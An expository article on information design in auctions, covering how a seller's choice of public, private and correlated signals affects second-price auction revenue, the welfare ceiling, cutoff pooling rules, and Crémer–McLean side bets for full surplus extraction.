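# Correlated information structures in auctions: how a seller can earn almost the full expected welfare

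## Auctions in which the seller decides what bidders know

In standard auction theory, each bidder knows what the item is worth to her and the seller does not. In many markets, however, the seller is better informed. A website that auctions each ad view separately has a detailed record of who the visitor is, while the advertisers may know only what sort of people use the site. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions* (Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues, 2022) takes this as its main case and adds second-hand goods, insurance and private equity. The seller's advantage is smaller in art and antiques, because a buyer who distrusts the catalogue or finds it too thin can pay for her own appraisal. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (Tian, 2026) builds this possibility into the theory.

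Before the bidding opens, the seller decides how much to tell each bidder. This choice affects revenue even when the auction rules stay fixed, because bids depend on what bidders believe. Information design is the study of such choices. One of its main results for auctions is that, under some conditions, a seller who chooses the messages well can collect almost all the value that the sale creates.

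### The second-price auction

Most of this work fixes the auction format as a second-price auction. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey was looking for a sealed-bid equivalent of the ordinary ascending auction, where bidding stops roughly when the buyer with the second-highest value drops out, so the winner pays about that value.

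Under this rule, a bidder who knows her value should bid it. Suppose the item is worth 10 to her. Her bid determines whether she wins, but the best rival bid sets the price she pays. If she bids 8, the result changes only when the best rival bid is between 8 and 10, and then she loses an item she could have bought at a profit. If she bids 12, the result changes only when the best rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then she wins but pays more than the item is worth to her. Bidding 10 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other bid whatever the rivals do. The argument assumes that bidders do not collude and that the seller follows the rules. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids, so that nobody could insert a fake one just below the highest.

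### A seller who sees the cards

To analyse bidders who do not know each other's values, Vickrey imagined a parlor game. Each player draws a card from a deck whose composition everyone knows, looks at the number on it, and bids without seeing the other cards. Later literature calls the known composition of the deck a common prior, meaning a shared probability distribution over values. John Nash had supplied a general theory of games in 1950, but according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), realistic auctions could not be studied until Vickrey and John Harsanyi extended his framework to players with private information.

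In these auctions, the seller sees every bidder's value, while the bidders initially see none, not even their own. In *Signaling Schemes for Revenue Maximization*, Emek, Feldman and colleagues (2012) study a version in which one good is drawn at random from a list with known probabilities. The auctioneer observes which good it is, and the bidders know only the probabilities. In *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) work directly with the bidders' values, v₁ to v_N, and allow them to be correlated.

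The assumption that bidders know nothing beyond the prior is strong, as Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues acknowledge. Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, relaxes it by letting each bidder know at the outset which interval her value lies in. The stronger assumption is still the natural starting point because it gives the seller the most control over what bidders know.

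The seller chooses an information structure, which is a rule that assigns a list of signals, one per bidder, to every possible list of true values, possibly at random. The seller announces the rule before the values are drawn and then has to follow it. Without this commitment, the seller would look at the values and always send whichever message raised bids the most, so bidders would learn to ignore the messages. With commitment, a favourable message remains informative because everyone knows how often the rule produces it when the item is poor.

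Bidders turn a signal into a belief by Bayes' rule. In the setting of Emek and colleagues, let p(j) be the prior probability of good j, and let S(σ, j) be the probability that the rule produces signal σ when the good is j. On seeing σ, a bidder revises the probability of good j to

S(σ, j) · p(j) / Σₖ S(σ, k) · p(k),

where the sum runs over all the goods. Averaging her values for the different goods with these new probabilities gives her posterior average, the expected value of the item to her given what she has heard.

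An example from the same paper shows how much this step can matter. There are ten bidders and ten equally likely goods, and each bidder wants only the good with her own number, which she values at 1.

- If the seller says nothing, everyone's posterior average is 1/10 and the price is 1/10.
- If the seller names the good, one bidder bids 1, the others bid 0, and the price is 0.
- If the seller sorts the goods into pairs beforehand and announces only the pair, two bidders each think there is an even chance that the item is theirs. Both bid 1/2, and the price is 1/2.

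The item is always worth 1 to some bidder. The seller earns five times as much by giving bidders partial information as by giving them none, and earns nothing by giving them full information.

All ten bidders hear the same announcement there, so the signal is public. A private signal goes to only one bidder, and the seller can send different private signals to different bidders. In both cases the seller's rule for choosing signals is common knowledge, so a bidder with a private signal knows how the seller decides what to tell her rivals, but not what they heard. Badanidiyuru, Bhawalkar and Xu (2017), in *Targeting and Signaling in Ad Auctions*, point out that when the signal is public, a bidder needs to know only the average value of the item to her when that signal appears, not the whole rule. She can learn this average from experience if the auction repeats often enough.

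### Calibrated signals

Signals can be words, colours or categories, but it is convenient to let them be numbers on the same scale as the values. A signal is then calibrated if it equals the average of the true value over all the occasions on which the seller sends it. For bidder i,

E[vᵢ | sᵢ = s] = s for every signal s that she might receive.

The idea of calibration comes from forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which she announces a 30 percent chance. *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues, 2021) imposes this condition on estimates of the probability that an ad is clicked, but the definition works for any uncertain quantity, including the item's value.

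The two extreme calibrated rules are full disclosure, where the signal is the bidder's true value (sᵢ = vᵢ), and no disclosure, where the signal is always the prior average (sᵢ = E[vᵢ]). The prior average gives the bidder no new information but is correct on average. The seller can also disclose part of the information. For example, if a bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller might tell her only which half it falls in, and the calibrated signals are then 1/4 and 3/4. The calibration condition applies to each bidder separately, so the seller may also tell one bidder everything and another nothing.

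Calibration prevents the seller from making a bidder optimistic on average, because her average signal must equal her average value. A signal that overstates some low values must also be sent for some higher values, which it understates. But calibration applies to each bidder's signal separately, so it does not directly restrict which combinations of signals the seller sends to the bidders. Most of the seller's flexibility comes from choosing these combinations.

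### When a bidder should not bid her average

Emek and colleagues prove that with a public signal, bidding the posterior average is a dominant strategy. Vickrey's argument still applies, with the average in place of the known value, because no other bidder has heard anything that she has not. The same holds for private signals if the values are independent and each bidder's signal depends only on her own value, with any randomness drawn independently for each bidder. A rival's bid then contains no information about the item's value to her, and Sorokin uses this fact to justify bidding the average.

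Other private signals can break the argument. An information structure is correlated if seeing a rival's signal would change a bidder's estimate of her own value, given her own signal. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give a small example with two equally likely states, in which the seller tells bidder 2 everything and bidder 1 nothing:

| True values (bidder 1, bidder 2) | Probability | Signals (bidder 1, bidder 2) | Bidder 1's estimate from her own signal | Bidder 1's estimate if she saw both signals |
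|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1/2 | (4, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| (7, 7) | 1/2 | (4, 7) | 4 | 7 |

Both bidders' signals are calibrated. Bidder 1's signal never varies, so the two signals are statistically independent. The structure is still correlated in the sense just defined, because bidder 2's signal reveals bidder 1's value.

Bidder 2 knows her value and bids it. If bidder 1 bids her average of 4, she beats a bid of 2 and loses to a bid of 7, so she wins only when the item is worth 1 to her, and she pays 2 for it. If she bids above 7, she still takes that loss half the time, and the rest of the time she pays 7 for an item worth 7 to her. Her best option is to bid below 2 and lose. This is the winner's curse, in which winning is itself bad news about the item. Bidder 1's low bid now sets the price, so revenue is below 2, whereas telling both bidders everything or telling them nothing would have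 earned 4 on average. Correlated signals therefore don't guarantee higher revenue, which depends on which signals the seller ties to which values.

When a bidder's best bid depends on what rivals heard and how they respond, a prediction has to cover all the bidders at once. The standard prediction is Bayes Nash equilibrium. A strategy assigns a bid, or a lottery over bids, to each signal a bidder might receive. A set of strategies, one per bidder, is a Bayes Nash equilibrium if no bidder could raise her expected gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. In the example, it is an equilibrium for bidder 1 to bid 1 and bidder 2 to bid 2 or 7, depending on her signal. It is also an equilibrium if bidder 1 bids 0 instead, but then the seller earns nothing. This suggests that the seller's revenue can depend heavily on which equilibrium the bidders play.

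Liu and colleagues define revenue as the expected second-highest bid, and bidder surplus as the expected value that bidders receive minus what they pay. The two add up to expected welfare, the expected value of the item to whoever gets it. Welfare is greatest when the allocation is efficient, meaning that the item always goes to the bidder who values it most, so maximum welfare is the expected highest value among the bidders. Revenue cannot exceed this maximum, because bidders can stay away from an auction in which they expect to lose money. Full extraction means that revenue equals the maximum or comes arbitrarily close to it.

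### Two bidders with uniform values

One example is the standard of comparison throughout. Two bidders have values drawn independently from the uniform distribution on [0, 1].

The chance that both values fall below t is t². The higher value therefore has density 2t, and its average is the integral of 2t² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The sum of the two values averages 1, so the lower value averages 1/3. These are the two-bidder cases of formulas that Vickrey derived for N bidders, N/(N+1) for the highest value and (N−1)/(N+1) for the second-highest.

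Under full disclosure, both bidders bid their values, the price is the lower value, and the seller earns 1/3 on average. Under no disclosure, both bid 1/2, a coin toss picks the winner, and the seller earns 1/2 for certain. The seller might also tell each bidder privately which half of the range her value lies in. Each then bids 1/4 or 3/4, and the price is 3/4 only if both values are in the upper half, which happens a quarter of the time. The seller earns 3/8 on average.

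| What each bidder learns about her value | Revenue | Bidder surplus | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact number | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Which half of [0, 1] it lies in | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Telling the bidders nothing raises the most revenue of these three policies but produces the least welfare. The bidders earn no surplus, yet revenue is still 1/6 below the maximum of 2/3. This is because the item is assigned by coin toss, so half the time it goes to the bidder who values it less, and welfare in those cases is lower by 1/3 on average.

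## The ceiling on revenue, and why ordinary disclosure stays below it

In the example with two uniform bidders, no voluntary auction can earn more than 2/3, whatever the seller tells the bidders. The proof works for any number of bidders and any distribution of values. Let M be the expected highest value among the bidders, which is the maximum expected welfare. For a given auction, let W be expected welfare, B bidder surplus and R revenue.

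- R = W − B. The seller receives exactly what the bidders pay, so revenue is the value that bidders receive minus the part they keep.
- W ≤ M. Whatever the values turn out to be, at most one bidder gets the item, and her value cannot exceed the highest one.
- B ≥ 0. A bidder who stays away gets nothing and pays nothing, so in equilibrium no bidder expects to lose money.

Together these give R ≤ M. The argument doesn't depend on the second-price rule or any property of the signals, so it applies to every auction format and information structure. It also requires only a weak form of voluntary participation, since even a bidder who must decide whether to take part before seeing her signal will refuse an auction that loses her money on average. Bidders who misread their signals and bid too much can push revenue above M, but they would then do better not to take part.

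### Where the missing revenue goes

Substituting W − B for R gives the distance between revenue and the ceiling:

M − R = (M − W) + B.

Revenue falls short of the ceiling by M − W, the welfare lost when the item goes to the wrong bidder, plus B, the surplus bidders keep. Neither amount can be negative, so if revenue is within e of the ceiling, each is at most e.

So a seller who wants nearly all of M has to allocate the item almost efficiently. Suppose revenue is within 0.01 of M. Then the item goes at most one time in ten to a bidder whose value is at least 0.1 below the highest, because more frequent errors of that size would reduce expected welfare by more than 0.01. The item can go more often to a bidder whose value is only slightly below the highest, because this loses little welfare.

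An efficient allocation is not enough on its own, because the winner may pay far less than the item is worth to her. The two-bidder example shows both kinds of loss:

| What each bidder learns about her value | Lost welfare | Bidder surplus | Total shortfall from 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact number | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Which half of [0, 1] it lies in | 1/24 | 1/4 | 7/24 |
| Nothing | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |

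More information gives bidders more surplus. Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues call this surplus an information rent, a profit that a bidder earns because of what she knows. Ganuza and Penalva (2006) prove in *On Information and Competition in Private Value Auctions* that more precise information also makes the allocation more efficient, but that the auctioneer supplies less of it than efficiency requires.

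To reach the ceiling, a seller has to eliminate both losses at once. Without correlation in the sense defined earlier, she has two natural ways to try. She can make the same announcement to everyone, or she can give each bidder information only about that bidder's own value.

### Announcing something to everyone

Dughmi, Immorlica and Roth (2018), in *Constrained Signaling in Auction Design*, study a seller who has only a limited stock of messages. They also prove a bound on revenue that holds when the stock is unlimited. Pick any bidder i and remove her. With all the bidders present, the best public signal in a second-price auction earns at most the welfare that the others could generate without her:

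R ≤ E[max vⱼ over all j ≠ i], for every bidder i.

To prove this, consider one announcement at a time. Every bidder bids her posterior average, and the price is the second-highest bid. If bidder i bids highest, the price equals the highest bid among the others. Otherwise, the highest bid among the others is the winning bid, and the price cannot exceed it. In both cases, the price is at most the highest posterior average among the others. The average of this bound over all announcements is the welfare of an auction without bidder i, which cannot exceed the expected highest value among the remaining bidders.

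With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, removing one leaves a single bidder whose value averages 1/2. The seller therefore cannot earn more than 1/2 with public signals, and can earn that much by disclosing nothing.

Removing bidder i lowers the highest value only when she has it, and then by her lead over the runner-up, which is her profit under full disclosure. So with public signals, revenue falls short of the ceiling M by at least the expected profit that any one bidder would earn under full disclosure, which is 1/6 in the example. The bound reaches M only if no bidder ever has the highest value alone. In that case full disclosure already earns M, because two bidders who share the top value bid the price up to it.

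Public signals can earn the seller much more than silence when there are more than two bidders. Suppose three bidders have independent uniform values, and the seller publicly names the two with the highest values without revealing which is higher. The highest of the three values averages 3/4 and the middle one 1/2, so each named bidder estimates her own value at 5/8. Both bid that amount, and the seller earns 5/8, compared with 1/2 under either silence or full disclosure. The winner keeps no surplus on average, so revenue falls 1/8 short of the ceiling of 3/4 only because the tie is broken at random and the item sometimes goes to the bidder with the lower value. Other public signals might do slightly better, but none can earn more than 2/3, the expected highest value of two bidders.

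The seller does worse when the bidders want different things. In the earlier example with ten bidders and ten goods, each bidder wants only her own good, and the seller earns 1/2 by sorting the goods into pairs. No public signal can beat that, because after any announcement the bidders' chances of getting their own good add up to 1, so the second-highest chance is at most 1/2. The ceiling is 1, so even the best public signal earns only half of it. Emek and colleagues prove that when the seller knows the bidders' values, some revenue-maximising public signal preserves at least half of maximum welfare.

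Dughmi and colleagues use a similar pairing to guarantee a minimum revenue. Suppose the seller announces only who values the item most. That bidder wins, but her rivals know that they value it less, so the price may be low. If the seller instead merges these announcements in pairs, bidders hear only that the highest value belongs to one of two named people. Both now have a reason to bid, and the revenue from each pair is at least the smaller of their two contributions to welfare. If the seller ranks the bidders by contribution and pairs neighbours in the ranking, total revenue is at least half of the welfare contributed by everyone except the largest contributor.

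### Telling each of two bidders about her own value

Now suppose that the values are independent and that the seller sends each bidder a private, calibrated signal about her own value only. Each bidder then bids her signal, as shown earlier. With two bidders the price is the lower signal, and

E[min(s₁, s₂)] ≤ min(E[s₁], E[s₂]) = min(E[v₁], E[v₂]).

The inequality holds because the lower of two numbers never exceeds either of them, so its average cannot exceed either average. The equality follows from calibration, which requires each bidder's average signal to equal her average value. The right-hand side is the seller's revenue from disclosing nothing, so with two bidders, own-value signals can never earn the seller more than that.

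Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues prove this for auctions in which advertisers pay per click. They use Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a curved function's values with the function's value at the average input. They add that the seller earns strictly less from full disclosure than from disclosing nothing if each bidder sometimes has the higher value.

When both bidders have the same average value, the size of the loss is easy to calculate. The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them, so

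R = E[v] − ½ · E[|s₁ − s₂|].

In the uniform example, full disclosure puts the bids 1/3 apart on average, which is why it earns 1/6 less than silence.

Any information that makes the two bids differ therefore lowers the seller's revenue, even if it helps the item go to the bidder who values it most. The argument assumes that each bidder's signal is still her best estimate of her own value after she takes her rival's signal into account. Correlated scores in click-through auctions break that assumption, so the bound does not apply to them.

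### Why a third bidder changes the answer

With three bidders the price is the middle bid, and the middle of three numbers can be higher than their average. Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues give a small example in which this matters. They state it with click probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same for values. Each of three bidders independently values the item at 1 with probability 1/3 and at 0 otherwise. The ceiling on revenue is the probability that at least one of them values it at 1, which is 19/27.

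If the seller discloses everything, the price is 1 when at least two bidders value the item at 1, and revenue is 7/27. If she discloses nothing, everybody bids 1/3 and revenue is 9/27. The seller can also disclose partially, using two signals. A bidder who values the item at 1 always receives the high signal. A bidder who values it at 0 receives the high signal with probability 5/8, and otherwise learns that her value is 0. Each bidder receives the high signal with probability 3/4, and her value is 1 in 4/9 of those cases, so the calibrated high signal is 4/9. At least two bidders receive it with probability 27/32, so revenue is 4/9 · 27/32 = 3/8.

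The same method of splitting the shortfall shows why the partial policy wins. The last row adds the public announcement of the two highest bidders, with ties resolved at random:

| Policy | Revenue | Lost welfare | Bidder surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose everything | 0.259 | 0 | 0.444 |
| Disclose nothing | 0.333 | 0.370 | 0 |
| Partial private signals | 0.375 | 0.266 | 0.063 |
| Name the top two publicly | 0.481 | 0.222 | 0 |
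| Ceiling | 0.704 | 0 | 0 |

The partial policy allocates the item better than silence does because it keeps some bidders with worthless matches out of contention. It also gives the same high signal to an average of 2.25 bidders, so the winner usually faces a rival who bids as much as she does. She profits only when no one else has that signal.

As the number of bidders grows, disclosure becomes more attractive for a related reason. Information spreads the bids out because some bidders get good news and others get bad news. With two bidders, the one who got the worse news sets the price, but with many bidders, probably at least two got good news and their competition sets the price. For N bidders with independent uniform values, full disclosure earns (N−1)/(N+1), while silence earns 1/2 for any N. Full disclosure therefore earns less than silence with two bidders, the same with three, and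 more with four or more.

In 2009, Simon Board studied disclosure in an ascending auction where signals are independent across bidders. According to Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues, he showed that disclosure lowers revenue when there are two bidders, but that in a symmetric model full disclosure earns more than no disclosure once there are enough bidders.

### The best rule when signals concern only the bidder's own value

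A seller can also choose a policy between full disclosure and silence. Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues find the best such policy for N bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. In their model, each bidder's signal can depend only on her own value, the signals cannot share a source of randomness, and the seller must use the same rule for everyone.

Under the best such rule, bidders with values below a cutoff learn their values exactly, while those above it learn only that they are above it. All bidders above the cutoff therefore share one estimate and make the same bid. This works because a bidder with a high value tends to win by a wide margin, and pooling her with other high bidders removes much of her profit. A winner with a low value has probably beaten rivals with similar values, so she earns little and the seller gains little by hiding information from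 her.

The position of the cutoff depends on the number of bidders and on nothing else. To see why, let q be the fraction of values below the cutoff. Let S(q) be the probability that the second-highest of N bidders is below it:

S(q) = N·q^(N−1)·(1−q) + q^N.

The value at the cutoff is v, and the average value above it is m. Lowering the cutoff slightly reduces q by a small amount dq.

- With probability S′(q)·dq, the second-highest bidder was just below the old cutoff and is now in the pool. Her bid rises from v to m, so revenue rises by m − v.
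- With probability 1 − S(q), the second-highest bidder was already in the pool. Her bid falls because the pool now contains some lower values, and the fall is (m − v)·dq/(1−q).

At the best cutoff the gain and the loss are equal. The factor m − v appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

S′(q)·(1−q) = 1 − S(q).

For three bidders, S(q) = 3q² − 2q³, and the condition reduces to 6q = 1 + 2q, which gives q = 1/4. The seller should therefore pool the top three quarters of values. The partial policy in the three-bidder example does this by sending the high signal to all the bidders with value 1 and to enough of those with value 0 to make up three quarters. Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues also report that with two or three bidders, relaxing the equal-treatment requirement would not help the seller. The most the seller can earn from own-value signals in that example is therefore 3/8, while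 the ceiling is 19/27.

The pool contains about two bidders on average, with the number falling from 2.25 when there are three bidders towards about 1.79 as the number of bidders grows. Two equal bids at the top are enough to eliminate the winner's profit, and a larger pool would make the allocation worse. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (2026) finds the same structure in an example equivalent to five bidders, with a cutoff near 0.6, and explains that the pool sustains competition among the bidders with the highest values but reduces efficiency.

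With uniform values the formulas give the following revenues:

| Bidders | Share of values below the cutoff | Disclose nothing | Disclose everything | Best symmetric own-value rule | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.629 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.909 |

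The best rule never reaches the ceiling if values vary. Suppose a bidder's signal is sometimes above some number t and sometimes below it. Because signals are independent across bidders, sometimes exactly one bidder has a signal above t. She wins and pays less than her estimate of the item's value, so she earns a positive surplus. Bidder surplus is therefore zero only if the signals never vary, in which case every bidder makes the same bid and a lottery decides who gets the item.

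In the uniform case, the shortfall rises from 0.167 to 0.197 when a third bidder joins, then shrinks as more bidders are added because the two highest values move closer together. The shortfall need not shrink when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that very high values are fairly common. Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues find that pooling then still earns substantially more than full disclosure, even with many bidders.

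Two papers from October 2026 relax the cutoff rule's assumption that bidders start out knowing nothing and can learn only from the seller. Sorokin finds that a version of the rule still holds if each bidder already knows an interval that contains her value. With two bidders, the seller should again add no information. With more bidders, she should reveal exact values in the lower intervals and add no information in the higher ones, with at most some partial pooling in between. Tian finds that the rule can fail if bidders can verify their values at a cost. In one case, a policy with two separate signals for the higher values beats every policy that pools them all together. In some settings with five or more bidders, full disclosure is the only optimal policy.

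### Letting the seller choose the auction as well

The cutoff result does not depend on the second-price rule. In this symmetric setting with independent values, first-price and all-pay auctions earn the same expected revenue as second-price auctions, so Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues can extend their result to those formats. But a seller might also set different prices for different bidders, or approach them one at a time.

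Dirk Bergemann and Martin Pesendorfer studied this larger problem in 2007. In their model the seller chooses both the signals and the auction rules, but each bidder's signal still concerns only her own value, and only she sees it. This resembles a private inspection, where the seller decides what a buyer may examine without learning what the buyer concludes. (A seller who saw the values herself and could set personal prices would not need an auction. She could simply offer the item to the right bidder for slightly less than it was worth to her.)

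According to *Algorithmic Information Disclosure in Optimal Auctions* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2024), the seller can do no better than divide each bidder's possible values into intervals and let the bidder learn which interval contains her value. The best policy may treat identical bidders differently.

One of their examples shows why unequal treatment helps. Two bidders each value the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller lets bidder 1 learn her own value and tells bidder 2 nothing, then offers the item to bidder 1 at a price of 2 and, if bidder 1 refuses, to bidder 2 at 1.5. Bidder 2 always accepts, because 1.5 is her average value. Revenue is ½ · 2 + ½ · 1.5 = 1.75, which equals the ceiling. No welfare is lost either, because bidder 1 gets the item when she values it at 2, the highest possible value, and otherwise it goes to bidder 2, who values it at least as much as she does.

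This success depends on having only two possible values. When Cai and colleagues add a third, so that each bidder values the item at 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the ceiling is 13/9 but the seller can earn at most 12/9. To earn that, the seller lets each bidder learn only whether their own value is 0, then offers the item at a price of 1.5 to one bidder and, if the first declines, to the other. The buyers keep no surplus on average, but the item sometimes goes to a bidder who values it at 1 when the other values it at 2. To prevent that, the seller would have to let bidders distinguish a value of 1 from a value of 2. A bidder with value 2 could then act as if their value were 1, and the seller would have to leave that bidder some profit to prevent this.

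With two uniform bidders, the sequential method also earns more than the second-price auction. Bidder 1 learns only which half of the range contains her value, and bidder 2 learns nothing. Bidder 1 accepts a price of 3/4 if her value is in the upper half. Otherwise bidder 2 buys at 1/2. The seller earns ½ · ¾ + ½ · ½ = 5/8, compared with 1/2 in a second-price auction where neither bidder learns anything and a ceiling of 2/3.

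Cai and colleagues prove that when values are independent, a seller who can choose any auction and gives each bidder a signal about only her own value can always earn at least 1 − 1/e of the ceiling, or about 63 percent. With n identical bidders, for example, the seller tells each one only whether her value is in the top 1/n of its distribution. The seller then offers the item to the bidders in turn at a price b, the average value in that top group, and the first bidder who was told her value is in the group buys it.

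At least one bidder has good news with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is always more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. The ceiling M is at most b, because each bidder has the highest value with probability 1/n, and her average value when she does cannot exceed b, her average over the top 1/n of her distribution. Revenue is therefore at least 63 percent of M. There is no such guarantee if bidders know their values from the start, because maximum welfare can then be arbitrarily many times the best possible revenue.

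These results assume that the seller provides the information for free. Cai and colleagues point out that a seller who could charge for it would earn the full expected welfare. With two uniform bidders, full disclosure gives each an expected surplus of 1/6. The seller could charge each bidder an entry fee of 1/6, reveal the values and then hold a second-price auction. The allocation would be efficient, and revenue would be 1/3 from the fees plus 1/3 from the auction, which equals the ceiling. But the bidders have to pay before they learn their values. A bidder who already knew that her value was v would expect a profit of only v²/2 from the auction, which covers the fee only if v is above about 0.58.

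## Side bets on correlated values: the result of Crémer and McLean

When bidders already know their values, the seller would like to charge each one an entry fee equal to her expected profit, but doesn't know what that profit is. If the bidders' values are correlated, the seller can get around this problem by making each bidder's fee depend on her rival's bid. Each bidder can infer something about her rival's value from her own, so bidders with different values expect to pay different fees on average.

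The general theory comes from Crémer and McLean's *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985) and its sequel, *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988). Here each bidder knows her own value from the start. The seller knows only the joint distribution of values, but may choose any payment rule, even one that charges losers. The values are statistically correlated, but in the simplest version a rival's bid tells a bidder nothing new about her own value, so there is no winner's curse.

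### A fee that depends on the rival's report

Suppose two bidders each value the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and their values match with probability 3/4. Both values are 1 with probability 3/8, so expected revenue is at most 3/8 · 1 + 5/8 · 2 = 13/8. In a second-price auction, the price is 2 if both values are 2, which also has probability 3/8, and 1 otherwise, so expected revenue is 11/8.

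The allocation is efficient, so the missing 1/4 is all bidder surplus. A bidder with value 1 never makes a profit. A bidder with value 2 makes a profit of 1 when her rival has value 1, to which she assigns probability 1/4, so her expected rent is 1/4.

Now the seller adds a side bet. Each bidder who takes part pays 3/8 if her rival reports 2 and receives 1/8 if her rival reports 1. The average cost of the bet depends on her value:

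- With value 2, it is 3/4 · 3/8 − 1/4 · 1/8 = 1/4.
- With value 1, it is 1/4 · 3/8 − 3/4 · 1/8 = 0.

The bet takes the whole rent from a bidder with value 2 and nothing from a bidder with value 1. Each of the two bidders has value 2 half the time, so the bets raise revenue by 1/4, to 13/8.

A bidder's best bid is still her true value, because her fee depends on her rival's report and not on her own bid. Whether she pays the fee or receives it, it changes her profit from every bid by the same amount. The fee therefore affects only her decision to take part. She breaks even on average if she does, and the seller can lower the fee slightly so that she expects a profit.

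She does not break even every time:

| Her value | Rival's value | Profit in the auction | Side bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −3/8 | −3/8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | +1/8 | +9/8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −3/8 | −3/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1/8 | +1/8 |

A bidder with value 1 whose rival has value 2 pays 3/8 and gets nothing. The scheme therefore works only if bidders commit themselves after learning their own values but before learning the outcome.

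### How different the beliefs must be

With two values and two possible reports, the seller had two equations to solve and two numbers to choose. In larger problems, a bidder's probabilities for the rival's reports form a table with one row for each value she might have. *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation* (Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, 2016) states the 1985 condition as a requirement that these rows be linearly independent. The seller can then find a single fee schedule with any desired average cost to the bidder at each value.

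The 1988 condition is weaker. It requires only that no row be an average of the other rows. The seller may then need several fee schedules and must let each bidder choose one. Here is a case that fails the first condition and passes the second:

| Her value | Rival reports 1 | Rival reports 2 | Rival reports 3 | Rival reports 4 | Her rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
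| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The rows for values 1 and 3 have the same sum as the rows for values 2 and 4, so under any single schedule, the average costs at values 1 and 3 add up to the same total as those at 2 and 4. But the rents add up to 0.3 at values 1 and 3 and to 1.9 at values 2 and 4, so the seller cannot collect them all with one schedule.

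The seller can capture the bidder's rent at every value by offering a menu of side bets. One bet pays the bidder 1 if the rival reports 1 or 2 and costs her 4 otherwise. It is fair for a bidder with value 1, since 0.8 · 1 = 0.2 · 4, but on average it costs a bidder with value 2 or 4 1.5 and a bidder with value 3 3. The seller builds a similar bet around the two likeliest reports for each of the other values, adds the rent for that value as a flat charge, and offers all four schedules. A bidder with value 4 is the most tempted to switch, by picking the schedule meant for value 1, which has no flat charge. Its bet would cost her 1.5 on average, exactly the rent she was trying to keep, and with slightly larger bets she would lose by switching.

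The choice of schedule does not affect the auction itself, so truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy. But Amarante (2003) points out in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* that the bidder has no dominant choice of schedule, because the best one depends on what she believes about her rival. Her choice in effect reveals that belief. The quadratic scoring rule, a standard tool in forecasting, elicits beliefs by rewarding honest probabilities. *Elicitability* (2025) explains that Crémer and McLean could not simply use it because such rules give the seller very little control over the average payment at each belief, and the seller needs that average to equal the rent.

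Even the weaker condition is sometimes stricter than necessary. The average cost of each schedule is a linear function of the bidder's beliefs, and she picks the cheapest schedule, so what she pays on average is a concave function of her beliefs. Albert and colleagues show that the seller can collect the full amount exactly when some concave function passes through the required payments. Such a function always exists if no belief is an average of the others. Otherwise, whether it exists depends on the payments. Their model has a single bidder, whose value is correlated with an outside signal that both sides see later. They also construct an example with n bidder types where a menu of schedules earns at least (n+1)/4 times as much as the best mechanism in which honesty is optimal for the bidder whatever the signal turns out to be.

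McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extended the theory to values that can fall anywhere in an interval. Their condition, which has the same form, is that no value's belief is an average of the beliefs at other values. This condition is necessary and sufficient for a finite menu to bring any continuous pattern of rents as close to zero as the seller likes.

Strong positive correlation does not guarantee this. In a counterexample from McAfee and Reny, a bidder with value t in [0, 1] assigns density 1 + (2s − 1)t to a rival's value of s. A higher t makes high rivals more likely, yet every belief is a weighted average of the beliefs at t = 0 and t = 1. The expected fee from any menu is therefore concave in t, whereas the rent in a second-price auction is t²/2 − t³/2 + t⁴/3, which is convex. If t is uniformly distributed, a concave fee that never exceeds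 the rent averages at most 1/12, the rent at t = 1/2. The average rent is 13/120, so the best menu leaves the bidder 23 percent of it.

### Weak correlation and large bets

In the two-value example, let p be the probability that the values match. For p above 1/2, the side bet that extracts everything consists of

- a fee of p(1 − p)/(2p − 1) if the rival reports 2, and
- a payment to the bidder of (1 − p)²/(2p − 1) if the rival reports 1.

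With p = 0.51 the fee is about 12.5 and the payment about 12, although no value exceeds 2. At p = 1/2 the two beliefs coincide and the seller earns nothing from the bet. Full extraction is thus possible arbitrarily close to independence but not at independence itself, which many economists found suspicious.

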